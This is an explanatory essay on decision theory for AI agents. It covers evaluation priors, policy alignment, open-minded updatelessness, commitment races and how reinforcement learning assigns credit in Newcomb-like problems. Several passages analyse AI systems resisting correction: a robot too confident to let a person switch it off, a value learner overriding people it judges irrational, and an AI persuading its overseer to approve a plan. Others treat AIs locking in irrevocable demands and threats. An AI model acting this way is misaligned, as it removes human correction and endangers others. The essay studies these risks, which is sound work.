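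Some of the designer's uncertainty is empirical, meaning that she lacks facts about the world. The rest is specification uncertainty. Even if she knows how the world works well enough to eventually write it all down as a computer program, she doesn't know in advance what the program will look like. Marklund and colleagues assume that, with enough time, she could write down her preferences too, so they treat all of her uncertainty about r* as specification uncertainty. She reduces specification uncertainty by thinking and empirical uncertainty by gathering evidence. Dating her prior therefore means specifying how much reasoning she has done as well as what evidence she has, as with the digit of π.

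That assumption is generous, because many people would still be unsure what they wanted after thinking about it for years. It also doesn't apply to an auditor, who has to ask the designer what she wants or watch what she does, and can't find out by thinking harder.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), also treats the environment and the true reward function as random, but it does so because the agent doesn't know either of them. In both papers, value is an average of true reward, so readers can't tell from the algebra whose uncertainty it describes unless the authors state it.

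The outer expectation also covers the policy, so the score applies to the design process as well as the model it produces. Suppose a designer must choose between a cautious and a bold style of treatment. Before thinking about it, she gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the one she really wants. The right style is worth +10 to her and the wrong one −10. Her design process, which includes long interviews about her preferences, finds the right style 90% of the time, whichever style she really wants. Its performance is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, whereas always building a bold assistant, or always a cautious one, scores 0.

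The process has now produced a bold assistant. If she knows only that, she still expects it to be worth 8. If she then tests it, reflects and realises that she wanted caution, it is worth −10. The score of 8 was still correct for the process, and she would be right to use the process again, but she shouldn't release this assistant. Anyone deciding about a particular model needs a score that uses what people have learned about it.

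The choice of prior also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues compare performance with two other values, which they calculate from the same prior. The baseline value V∅ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what she can expect from a course of events unrelated to her preferences. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

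V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the worked example, the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, with one especially good location and one especially bad one. People have already moved the world close to the good location and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what they have achieved so far and 3.7 from improvements still to come. The orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is half-catastrophic.

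The figure of 7.8 depends on a prior that links the state of the world to what people want. If an agent's prior instead treated both the present state and future human activity as unrelated to r*, the baseline value would also be 0. The definition only makes sense when the baseline exceeds the orthogonal value, so under that prior the agent would have no human achievement to undo. A designer is much less likely than an agent to leave out this link.

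### When the designer is not the principal

In this model only the designer's preferences matter, so she is also the principal. A company that sells a robot designs it for someone else. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which studies when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off, describes a designer who programs the robot for an unknown customer. The designer has a prior over how much customers will value the robot's actions, which might come from market research.

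Suppose 70% of customers would value some action at +10 and the other 30% at −20. A robot that always takes the action is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 to the designer, but −20 to a customer who knows she is in the minority. Both are right, because the designer is evaluating the robot for all customers and the customer is evaluating it only for herself.

The robot could give the customer a chance to stop it before it acts. If customers make the right decision 95% of the time, and a stopped action is worth 0, waiting is worth 0.7 × 9.5 − 0.3 × 1 = +6.35 by the designer's prior. But a robot that is 99% sure that customers want the action will not wait, because by its own prior, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4. It would wait only if its confidence were below about 97%. *The Off-Switch Game* warns designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident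 one is ineffective.

### Policy alignment

An AI that serves a person could learn what she wants and then pursue it using its own beliefs, an approach often known as value learning. Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that it should do what is best by her beliefs and her utilities together. Write P_H and U_H for the human's probabilities and utilities, P_R for the robot's probabilities, and "R(e) = a" for the proposition that the robot takes action a when its information is e. Demski's robot chooses the a that maximises

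Σₛ P_H(s | R(e) = a) U_H(s)

and the robot he compares it with maximises

Σₛ P_R(s | R(e) = a) U_H(s)

where the sum runs over all states of the world s. The formulas condition on how the robot would respond to e, and not on e itself, so both robots are updateless. Demski wanted to make sure that the second one couldn't fail merely because it had updated. His proposal also avoids a difficulty for value learning, because a person's behaviour doesn't reveal which part of her preferences is belief and which is utility. His robot only needs the two in combination.

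His main example is counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin. The AI has the first million digits in memory when it starts up, so they are part of its prior, while the human knows at most a hundred. Suppose the predictor picks the 500,000th digit without knowing its value. The human gives even and odd equal weight, so she wants an AI that pays. The AI knows that it would lose 100 on this digit, so it refuses. If the predictor approaches the human instead, the AI may try to stop her from taking part.

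One commenter thought the AI was right to save her the 100 if it knows the digit, and found it odd that she would want it to pay when she knows that it knows. Demski conceded that the example wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects paying in counterfactual mugging, and offered another. A predictor puts 1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and 10 if it predicts that the AI will take all of it. The AI happens to know a proof of what the predictor does. An AI that acts on its own beliefs takes everything, because it already knows how much is there, and gets 10. A human who hasn't seen the proof and trusts the predictor would expect the AI to get 500 by taking half.

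The commenter replied that such a proof would also determine what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not realise this, for instance if the predictor reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know the prediction without knowing its own action, and would no longer treat the two as connected. A robot can avoid this problem if its prior doesn't contain the proof, but a prior that leaves out too much causes other problems. Demski's solution is to use the human's prior. These examples depend on predictors, so they will matter most to readers who already accept the case for judging policies before seeing the evidence.

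In another example, which involves no predictor, an AI and a human disagree about whether a plan will succeed, and there is no time to test who is right. Suppose success is worth +100 to the human and failure −100. Given the evidence so far, the AI puts the probability of success at 0.9, and she puts it at 0.2. The plan's expected value is then +80 by the AI's beliefs and −60 by hers, so an AI that uses its own beliefs goes ahead, while a policy-aligned AI doesn't.

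Demski thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing. He admits that a well-designed value learner might never get into this position, because people want to be involved in big decisions and an AI that had learned this would consult them earlier. But a value learner that does get into this position can always override people it considers irrational if it is confident enough. A policy-aligned AI can think the plan is good and also think people would want it to hold back. Whether it holds back depends on what they actually believe, so policy alignment doesn't guarantee that it will accept correction.

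### Are human beliefs good enough?

The obvious objection is that people are often wrong, and an AI with better information shouldn't have to share their mistakes. The commenter's example was an AI that knows the winning lottery number but has no chance to explain how it knows. Its owner would see only a bad bet, but surely the AI should buy the ticket.

Demski answers that the person judging the policy has beliefs about the AI as well as the lottery. If she thinks the AI is well calibrated about lottery numbers, meaning that it is right about as often as its confidence implies, she will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever it is sure. If she thinks its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, she has no reason to want the ticket. Suppose the ticket costs 2, the prize is 10 million, and utility equals money. If she gives probability t to the AI being right when it is sure, the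 policy has an expected value of 10,000,000t − 2 per ticket, so she should approve it if t is above one in five million.

Almost any trust in the AI is enough here, because it can lose so little. The disputed plan requires much more. Its possible gain and loss are both 100, so she should let the AI go ahead only if she expects at least half of the plans on which they disagree in this way to succeed. If she knows that similar plans have usually worked, she no longer has a reason to put the probability of success at 0.2. If there is no such record, she may reasonably keep to her own judgment. The lottery example overstates the case for the AI's beliefs because it stipulates that the AI is right.

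The same reasoning answers part of the general complaint about human beliefs. A person can trust a method more than she trusts herself, and a policy-aligned AI can then use that method on her behalf. For example, if she trusts a planning program to solve scheduling problems, the AI can run it for her. The AI can also search far more plans than she could, so it isn't limited to copying what she would have done.

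Demski acknowledges, however, that her trust may be misplaced. Her beliefs may also be inconsistent, and the AI then has to decide which to respect, just as a value learner has to decide which of her choices were mistakes. She may be unable to imagine some of the situations the AI has to deal with. And the AI needs beliefs of its own to estimate hers. Demski considers this last problem less serious, because an AI that knows people would firmly reject a plan won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

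Wei Dai commented that whose prior the AI should use depends on what probabilities measure. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want a more intelligent AI to work out the correct prior and use that. If they only measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to use his. He was unsure which was true, and whether his present prior contained anything worth preserving. Demski replied that a person who knows she is confused will expect to be swayed by good arguments, so a policy based on her beliefs would already respond to them. He added that he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely".

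Some of this disagreement is about what alignment means. The first commenter would have been satisfied with an AI that had the true utility function and a perfect prior, even if nobody could check either. Demski wants people to have good reason to trust the AI, and an AI with a perfect prior that it can't justify would look overconfident to them. Demski's standard is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a system, because they can't tell from its answers whether its prior is perfect or confidently wrong.

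### Beliefs that the AI can change

The AI might instead explain its plan until the human agrees. But the explanation changes her beliefs, so they are no longer a fixed standard for judging the AI. An AI that aims to match her beliefs could then succeed by persuading her of whatever suits it.

Demski's formula uses the beliefs she holds at the start, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. Another commenter saw a difficulty when the AI has found the answer to a hard question. By her present beliefs, any particular answer is probably wrong, so it seems that the AI shouldn't tell her. If the formula allows "tell her the right answer" as a basic action, it could equally allow "do the right thing", and then limiting the formula to her beliefs would have no effect. Demski promised to try to write up a proof that his AI could do what he had claimed.

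The formula scores what the AI does in each state of information, so she can still approve of "say X if the planning program returns X" without having any opinion about X. This works as long as she understands where the answer comes from and has reason to trust it. It doesn't help with information she couldn't make sense of at all.

Her beliefs should therefore be dated too, from before the AI has had much chance to influence them. If she later learns something from a source the AI doesn't control, an evaluator can use her updated beliefs and report both scores. An auditor who has had no contact with the system can serve as a further check. As a compromise, another commenter on Demski's post suggested that engineers let the AI use its own beliefs but have it ask whenever its choice is far from the one policy alignment would recommend. This seems sensible where there is time to ask, but it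 doesn't help with the disputed plan.

### What to record about the prior

An evaluator who reports a score should say whose prior it uses and in what role that person or group holds it. If there are several principals, "the users' beliefs" isn't specific enough, because the users may disagree. The evaluator should also date the evidence behind the prior, say how much thought went into it, and separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what the designer or principal wants. Finally, the evaluator should say whose utilities the score uses, whether it applies to a design process or a finished policy, whether anyone installed the same prior in the agent, and whether the agent could have influenced whoever holds that prior.

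At the clinic, the company could report that "treat if positive" scores +1.16 per patient under the company's prior of 0.2, which it took from last year's patient records before training the assistant. It could also report that the assistant uses a prior of 0.9. It should add the thresholds for that policy, about 0.08 and 0.76. The director can then see that her prior of 0.1 falls between them and leads to the same choice. The auditor's prior of 0.05 is below the lower threshold and leads to a different choice, so the two of them need to find out whether more than 8% of the clinic's patients are ill.

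## Revising a fixed prior when a new possibility comes to light

An updateless agent's policy is only as good as its prior, and the prior may omit a possibility because nobody thought of it. Philosophers call it awareness growth when the agent later becomes aware of such a possibility.

Conditioning can't add a new possibility, because it only removes existing ones. Suppose the clinic's doctor has considered only two kinds of patient, ill (0.2) and healthy (0.8). It then occurs to her that some patients may have a different infection, which also turns the test positive and which the treatment makes worse. Her probabilities already sum to one, so the only value left for the infection is zero. P(infection | E) = P(infection and E)/P(E) then stays at zero whatever evidence E she collects.

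She could have reserved some probability for "something I haven't thought of". That might have made her more cautious, but once she thinks of the infection, she still has to decide how much of the reserve to give it. She also couldn't have planned for this case. Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that nobody can work out in advance how to respond to a particular new possibility, because anyone who considers it is already aware of it.

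### Scoring the policy again

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do at this point. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its policy. This is dynamically consistent, but the policy may be terrible if the prior left out something important. It may even be impossible to follow, if the agent has just learned of a rule that forbids the planned action. An open-minded agent does the following:

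1. At time 0, when it becomes updateless, it chooses the best policy under a prior over the possibilities it is aware of.
2. When a new possibility occurs to it, it works out what prior it should have had at time 0 over the larger set, by its present standards.
3. It uses that prior to score every policy that is consistent with what it has already done. It doesn't condition on what it has observed.
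4. It follows the best of these policies until its awareness grows again.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he can predict her perfectly and chooses his best response to her policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. He dares if her policy is to swerve when he dares, but swerves if her policy is to dare whatever he does, so her best policy is always to dare.

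A "crazy predictor" dares no matter what Alice's policy is. If c is the prior probability that she faces one, always daring has an expected score of −10c, because she crashes into crazy predictors and gets 0 from normal ones. Swerving when the predictor dares scores −1 against both types, so it is the better policy whenever c is above 1/10.

| Alice's policy | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
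| Always dare | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, certain that her opponent will swerve, but he dares too. It now occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she thinks she should have divided her prior equally between the two types, c is 0.5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call the equal split unrealistic and suggest she might instead consider what kinds of evolutionary process produce her opponents. If that led her to set c at 0.05, she would keep to her policy and crash.

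An agent that acted on its current beliefs would always swerve once the other driver had dared, because swerving gets −1 and daring gets −10, whichever type he is. Normal predictors would know this and always dare. With c at 0.05, Alice accepts a crash with the occasional crazy predictor because her policy of daring makes all the normal ones swerve.

### Opponents who make the agent aware on purpose

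If Alice would set c at 0.5, a normal predictor can take advantage of her. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 against him instead of 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the policy it then adopts does worse against that adversary than its old one.

Alice could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising would let predictors exploit her in this way. But she would then dare against crazy predictors too, a policy that scores −5 under her revised prior. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal under its revised prior, and they prefer optimality. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had set c at 0.5, she would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have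 exploited her too.

This defence depends on how accurate the revised prior is. If one predictor in twenty is crazy and Alice sets c at 0.5, she loses 1 per encounter, whereas her original policy would have lost 0.5 on average. An agent might want to bind itself to stay closed-minded for other reasons. Revising takes computation, and it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

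### How much the old prior constrains the new one

Macé and colleagues don't say how to set the revised prior. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. If the doctor gives infection probability x, illness gets 0.2(1 − x) and health gets 0.8(1 − x). Suppose every infected patient tests positive and treating one is worth −20. The policy "treat if positive" then scores 1.16(1 − x) − 20x, which is better than treating nobody only if x is below about 0.055. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine x. It doesn't help Alice at all, because she had considered only one type of predictor and has no ratio to preserve.

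Sometimes even the ratios between the old probabilities should change. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives probability 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. He then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as he would have if he had known about them from the start. Jan is now twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although the two were equally likely before.

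Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditioning on new evidence and asks what each implies for awareness growth. They all support the same rule for evidence, but here they come apart:

- Two of them compare plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected utility under the prior. They impose no constraint, because the possible worlds in the prior don't specify how awareness will grow, so the plans have no expected utility to compare.
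- Two others require the prior to be a weighted average of the beliefs one might later adopt. Someone who thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right could then plan to raise the right to 7/12 on learning to divide the left into socialists and communists, provided he planned an equally odd change in the other direction on learning to divide the right.
- The last two ask which new beliefs look best from the standpoint of the old ones. They forbid any change to the old probabilities when a known possibility divides into finer ones, which rules out the reasonable response to the ordoliberals. When a possibility is entirely new, as the crazy predictor is, they impose nothing.

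Pettigrew concludes that the response to awareness growth is "less often rigorously constrained" than the response to evidence. In his view, even the stricter arguments apply only while a person still accepts their prior, and discovering that it omitted a possibility is a common reason to stop accepting it. The discovery usually unsettles only some of the person's beliefs. Learning of a new political category, for example, may unsettle someone's beliefs about Jan, but not about how many white rhinos are left. He suggests that someone who no longer accepts their prior might set a new one over the larger set of possibilities and then condition it on all their evidence. An open-minded updateless agent also sets a new prior but does not condition it on the evidence.

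Philosophers who think the evidence always determines a single rational set of beliefs don't have this problem, provided they can say what those beliefs are. If the evidence allows more than one, Alice could reasonably set c at 0.05 and crash, or at 0.2 and swerve. Evaluators of such an agent should therefore report the threshold of 1/10 along with the revised prior.

### Telling new awareness from new evidence

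An open-minded agent has to revise its prior for new possibilities but not for observations, and one event often provides both. The predictor's daring makes Alice think of crazy predictors, and it is also strong evidence that she has met one. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, a normal predictor would have swerved, so conditioning would raise the probability that he is crazy to 1. She has to ignore this evidence when she works out what c should have been. If it shifts her answer even slightly, from 0.05 to 0.15, she will swerve and give normal predictors a reason to dare. New possibilities and evidence are even harder to separate in mathematics, where a proof can introduce a statement and establish it at the same time.

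Agents may also need to revise their priors for reasons other than discovering new possibilities. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), Demski (2024) imagines that the predictor from counterfactual mugging returns every week and asks for another 100 because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, she would have given the agent 10,000 each week that it would have paid on tails. Each payment adds 4,950 to the policy's score under the prior, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has handed over 10,000 and received nothing. The open-minded agent of Macé and colleagues would also keep paying, because it considered both results of the toss from the start.

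Demski expected that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* were less troubled, and one pointed out that the predictor could equally well appear once and ask for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly convinces people who already agree, and preferred another one. In it, an agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to being on Earth and 1/2 to being in "Lizard World", where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update. If the reward is 20,000, a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging scores 0.5 × 4,950 = 2,475, and a policy of refusing scores 10,000. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even after years of evidence that there are no lizards around. If Lizard World had a probability of only 1%, a reward above 490,050 would still make the agent refuse.

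An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior is likely to include many worlds like the one with the lizards. One commenter replied that it should also include worlds that punish what the lizards reward. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that all these worlds would cancel out.

### Letting the prior catch up

A condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning would fix this. Let Pₜ be the original prior conditioned on everything the agent has observed by time t. Under Eventual Learning, the agent at time t reasons updatelessly from an earlier set of beliefs, P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) is always a year behind t, the agent pays the weekly visitor for about a year and then stops. Stopping costs it 4,950 a week in expectation under the original prior. Demski claims that people who apply updateless decision theory to a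 problem usually assume the agent has learned which problem it faces, but doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

Another suggestion is that the agent choose its policy as a bargain between its interests after heads and its interests after tails, by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two cases. Suppose the agent starts with 500 and the predictor will visit five times. Never paying gives 500 × 500 = 250,000, and paying every time gives 0. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, slightly more than the 6,100,000 from paying three times, so the agent pays twice and then stops.

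Demski also argues that designers who don't know which prior to give an AI would want it to find out and use the right one. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that ordinary updateless agents already do this, because "find out, then act" is the best policy under the original prior. Demski replied with a similar example about values, in which people want either rainbows or puppies, with probability 1/2 each, and the AI will learn which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. Each hypothesis about values is usually assumed to apply only to the world in which it is true. A "nosy neighbor" hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would have made in the other world.

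| Policy | Score if each hypothesis counts its own world | Score if each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people turn out to want | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what they turn out not to want | 0 | 95 |

If the hypotheses are nosy, the AI fills the world with rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

A second commenter accepted that a fixed prior can prevent learning but thought there was no general fix, because an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Somebody might punish it for learning which prior it endorses, just as the predictor punishes it for learning how the coin landed. Demski answered that the agent could pay on some occasions and not on others. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that on each occasion the agent still has to give up the benefit of either learning or being predictable.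 That seems right, and how much it matters depends on how common such punishers are.

Counterfactual mugging showed that agents that update have a reason to rewrite themselves, but Demski pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

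### Commitment races

Agents may have a reason to commit before they have thought of everything relevant. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by consequences. Such agents tend to give in to credible threats, so committing first can be a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, but committing too early can be disastrous.

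DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand and discover only afterwards that the demands are incompatible.

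Both AIs may have chosen well by their own priors. Suppose the resource is worth 100, the AIs could have split it evenly, and conflict leaves both with nothing. If p is an AI's probability that the other will settle for 40, demanding 60 has an expected payoff of 60p, which is more than 50 whenever p is above 5/6. If both AIs set p at 0.9, both demand 60, and each expects 54 but gets 0. They could make their commitments revocable, so that each demands 60 unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may still prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

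Open-minded revision can help if an AI has failed to consider something, such as an unfamiliar idea of fairness that the other AI holds. Once it considers this, its p may fall below 5/6. But revision also gives others a new reason to race, because one AI can commit to an outrageous demand that the other has never imagined, expecting it to revise its prior and give in. Commenters who raised this objection concluded that the race would continue. Others replied that an open-minded agent gives in only where it would have chosen to if it had been aware of everything from the start. This shows that the agent isn't being irrational, but it doesn't stop two such agents from racing.

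A safe Pareto improvement is a change f to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. If **p** lists their original strategies, every agent must get at least as much from f(**p**) as from **p**, for every **p** under consideration. The general idea is to make conflict less destructive while bargaining as if it were still as destructive as before. The two AIs could keep their 60% demands but agree to simulate a war if the demands clash, and honour the result. If each is equally likely to win the whole resource, each expects 50 instead of 0, and they don't have to agree on a fair division. An AI could also give its successor a "surrogate goal", something new that others can threaten in place of what the AI originally cared about, so that any threat they carry out does less damage.

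This improves the outcome of a clash but doesn't change the incompatible demands or the priors behind them. It may also encourage higher demands. With the simulated war to fall back on, demanding 60 scores 60p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 10p, which is never less than the 50 from an even split. An AI that foresees this may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. An AI that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other would not, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence is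 necessary.

The AIs might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem, or refuse to take part and bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni cites 2024 results on when agents can avoid these problems, but the results assume that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. An early rule can also make an improvement impossible. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal.

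DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to leave it to them. Some critics think capable agents will avoid the problem by refusing to reward threats, so that nobody gains by threatening them. However, another agent may have already committed to a threat when it still expected them to give in. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

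## Finding out which evaluation date a training signal rewards

Designers usually train an agent by reinforcement learning instead of writing its policy by hand. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when reward follows it. How a training method assigns credit for reward can determine whether the agent learns to pay in counterfactual mugging, even if the designer never considered the question.

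### The policy gradient in counterfactual mugging

Suppose the agent pays after tails with probability q, and the predictor again decides whether to hand over the 10,000 by simulating it. Over many games, the average return is

J(q) = ½ × 10,000q − ½ × 100q = 4,950q

The average return therefore rises by 4,950 per unit of q.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average return, and they estimate that direction from sampled games. They multiply each game's return by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, which is 1/q if the agent paid and −1/(1 − q) if it refused. In a heads game the agent takes no action, so the game adds nothing to the estimate, however large the return. The average estimate is

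½ [q × (−100) × 1/q + (1 − q) × 0 × (−1/(1 − q))] = −50

A negative estimate lowers q. An agent that starts at q = 0.5 averages 2,475 per game, and training gradually reduces this to 0. Subtracting a constant baseline from the returns, a common way to reduce noise, leaves the average estimate at −50.

The mistake comes from a step in deriving the method. The probability of a whole game is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of agent terms and environment terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment terms drop out because they don't contain the policy's parameters. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise treats everything except the policy as constant. This is correct at the clinic, where test results don't depend on how the assistant responds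 to them. In counterfactual mugging, however, the 10,000 arrives with probability q, which depends on the policy, and the missing term contributes ½ × q × 10,000 × 1/q = 5,000.

| Choices that receive credit | From heads games | From tails games | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the real agent's | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| The real and the simulated agent's | 5,000 | −50 | 4,950 |

The −50 is the −100 payoff from paying after tails times the probability of tails, so the standard estimate trains the agent by updated evaluation. Crediting the simulated choice trains it by its score before the toss. If the predictor runs the same network as the agent, the difference may depend only on whether the training software logs that run as an action or treats it as part of the environment. A predictor could also read q directly and pay 10,000q. Then there would be no simulated choice to log, so the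 trainer would have to estimate how the reward changes with the policy.

In their work on self-locating beliefs, Cooper and colleagues show that if other agents' behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy, models with added simulations can approximate that behaviour as closely as one likes, and the best policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem. But even with the right gradient, training may stop at a policy that is only better than its neighbours. In the first version of Dorothea's problem, an agent that begins by staying silent less than about 36% of the time would learn always to testify, although a better policy exists.

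### Learners that value actions

Other reinforcement learners, such as Q-learning, keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what these value-based learners do when rewards depend directly on the policy. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only that box, and the open box contains 5. For any given p, taking only the closed box gives an average reward of 10p and taking both gives 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

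Bell and colleagues study learners that eventually take only their top-rated actions and whose estimates would become accurate if their policy settled. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose every action is optimal given that policy. They call these policies strongly ratifiable, after a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which averages 5, while always taking one box averages 10. In counterfactual mugging, the only such policy is to refuse to pay.

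The loss can be much larger. In another of the paper's examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The second action's reward is −100(p − ½)², and the first action's is 1 higher. The best policy has p = 0.505 and averages about 0.5. Because the first action's reward is 1 higher whatever p is, a learner that settles on a policy must end up always taking the first action, which averages −24.

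A learner that stops exploring could settle on more policies, because it may never observe the reward that the actions it has abandoned would now bring. It could settle on taking one box simply because it no longer tries taking both, though designers could hardly rely on this happening.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one he predicts the agent will choose. The reward for surviving is 10, so the best policy picks each city half the time and averages 5. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for occasional random exploration never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on a policy. Learners that mix more smoothly can do better. Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that an agent caught in Aleppo gets 5, and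 the best policy is then to go there two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations at each setting, and the learners reliably found this mixture as long as their randomness faded slowly enough.

Even these learners fail in some problems. Bell and colleagues prove this for a problem they constructed, and suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw. But a learner that mostly plays rock learns that paper would win and switches to paper, then switches to scissors for the same reason. In their experiments, the learner kept cycling.

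The score also depends on what the predictor responds to. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers systems that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. Tossing a coin between "always Damascus" and "always Aleppo" scores 0 if Death responds in this way, and 5 if he knows only the overall probabilities.

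An early experiment seems to conflict with this. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), found that unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem when the predictor forecasts the particular action with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The million is usually there when the agent takes one box, so the agent can learn to take one box by averaging past rewards. Averaging doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because the payment and the prize never occur in the same game.

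The same difficulty arises with systems retrained after deployment. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, show that under certain assumptions, repeated retraining converges to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is best in the environment it has produced. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims instead for the policy with the highest value once the environment has responded to it. In counterfactual mugging, the stable policy is to refuse, which scores 0, and the performatively optimal policy is to pay. A policy that no longer changes with retraining may therefore be far from the best.

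### When an overseer assigns the reward

Many training signals come from someone who judges what the agent did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises the score an overseer gives it. The overseer scores an action by the utility she expects from it, so two decision theories are involved: the one she uses to calculate the score and the one the agent uses to maximise it.

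If the overseer sees how much money the agent ended up with in Newcomb's problem, she scores the agent by that amount, and her own decision theory has no effect. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an evidential agent expects 900,000 from taking one box and 101,000 from taking both, so it takes one, while a causal agent still takes both.

Suppose somebody invests the money out of sight and the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Any agent that wants a high score takes one box, because its action directly determines the score. If she is a causal theorist who thinks the closed box is full with probability x, she gives a score of 1,000,000x for one box and 1,000 more for both, so either agent takes both.

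| What the overseer sees | Her decision theory | Causal agent takes | Evidential agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

After the agent takes one box, a causal overseer also believes that the agent probably has a million. If she gives that estimate as the reward, she trains the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To train it to take both, she has to give a reward that differs from her best estimate of what happened.

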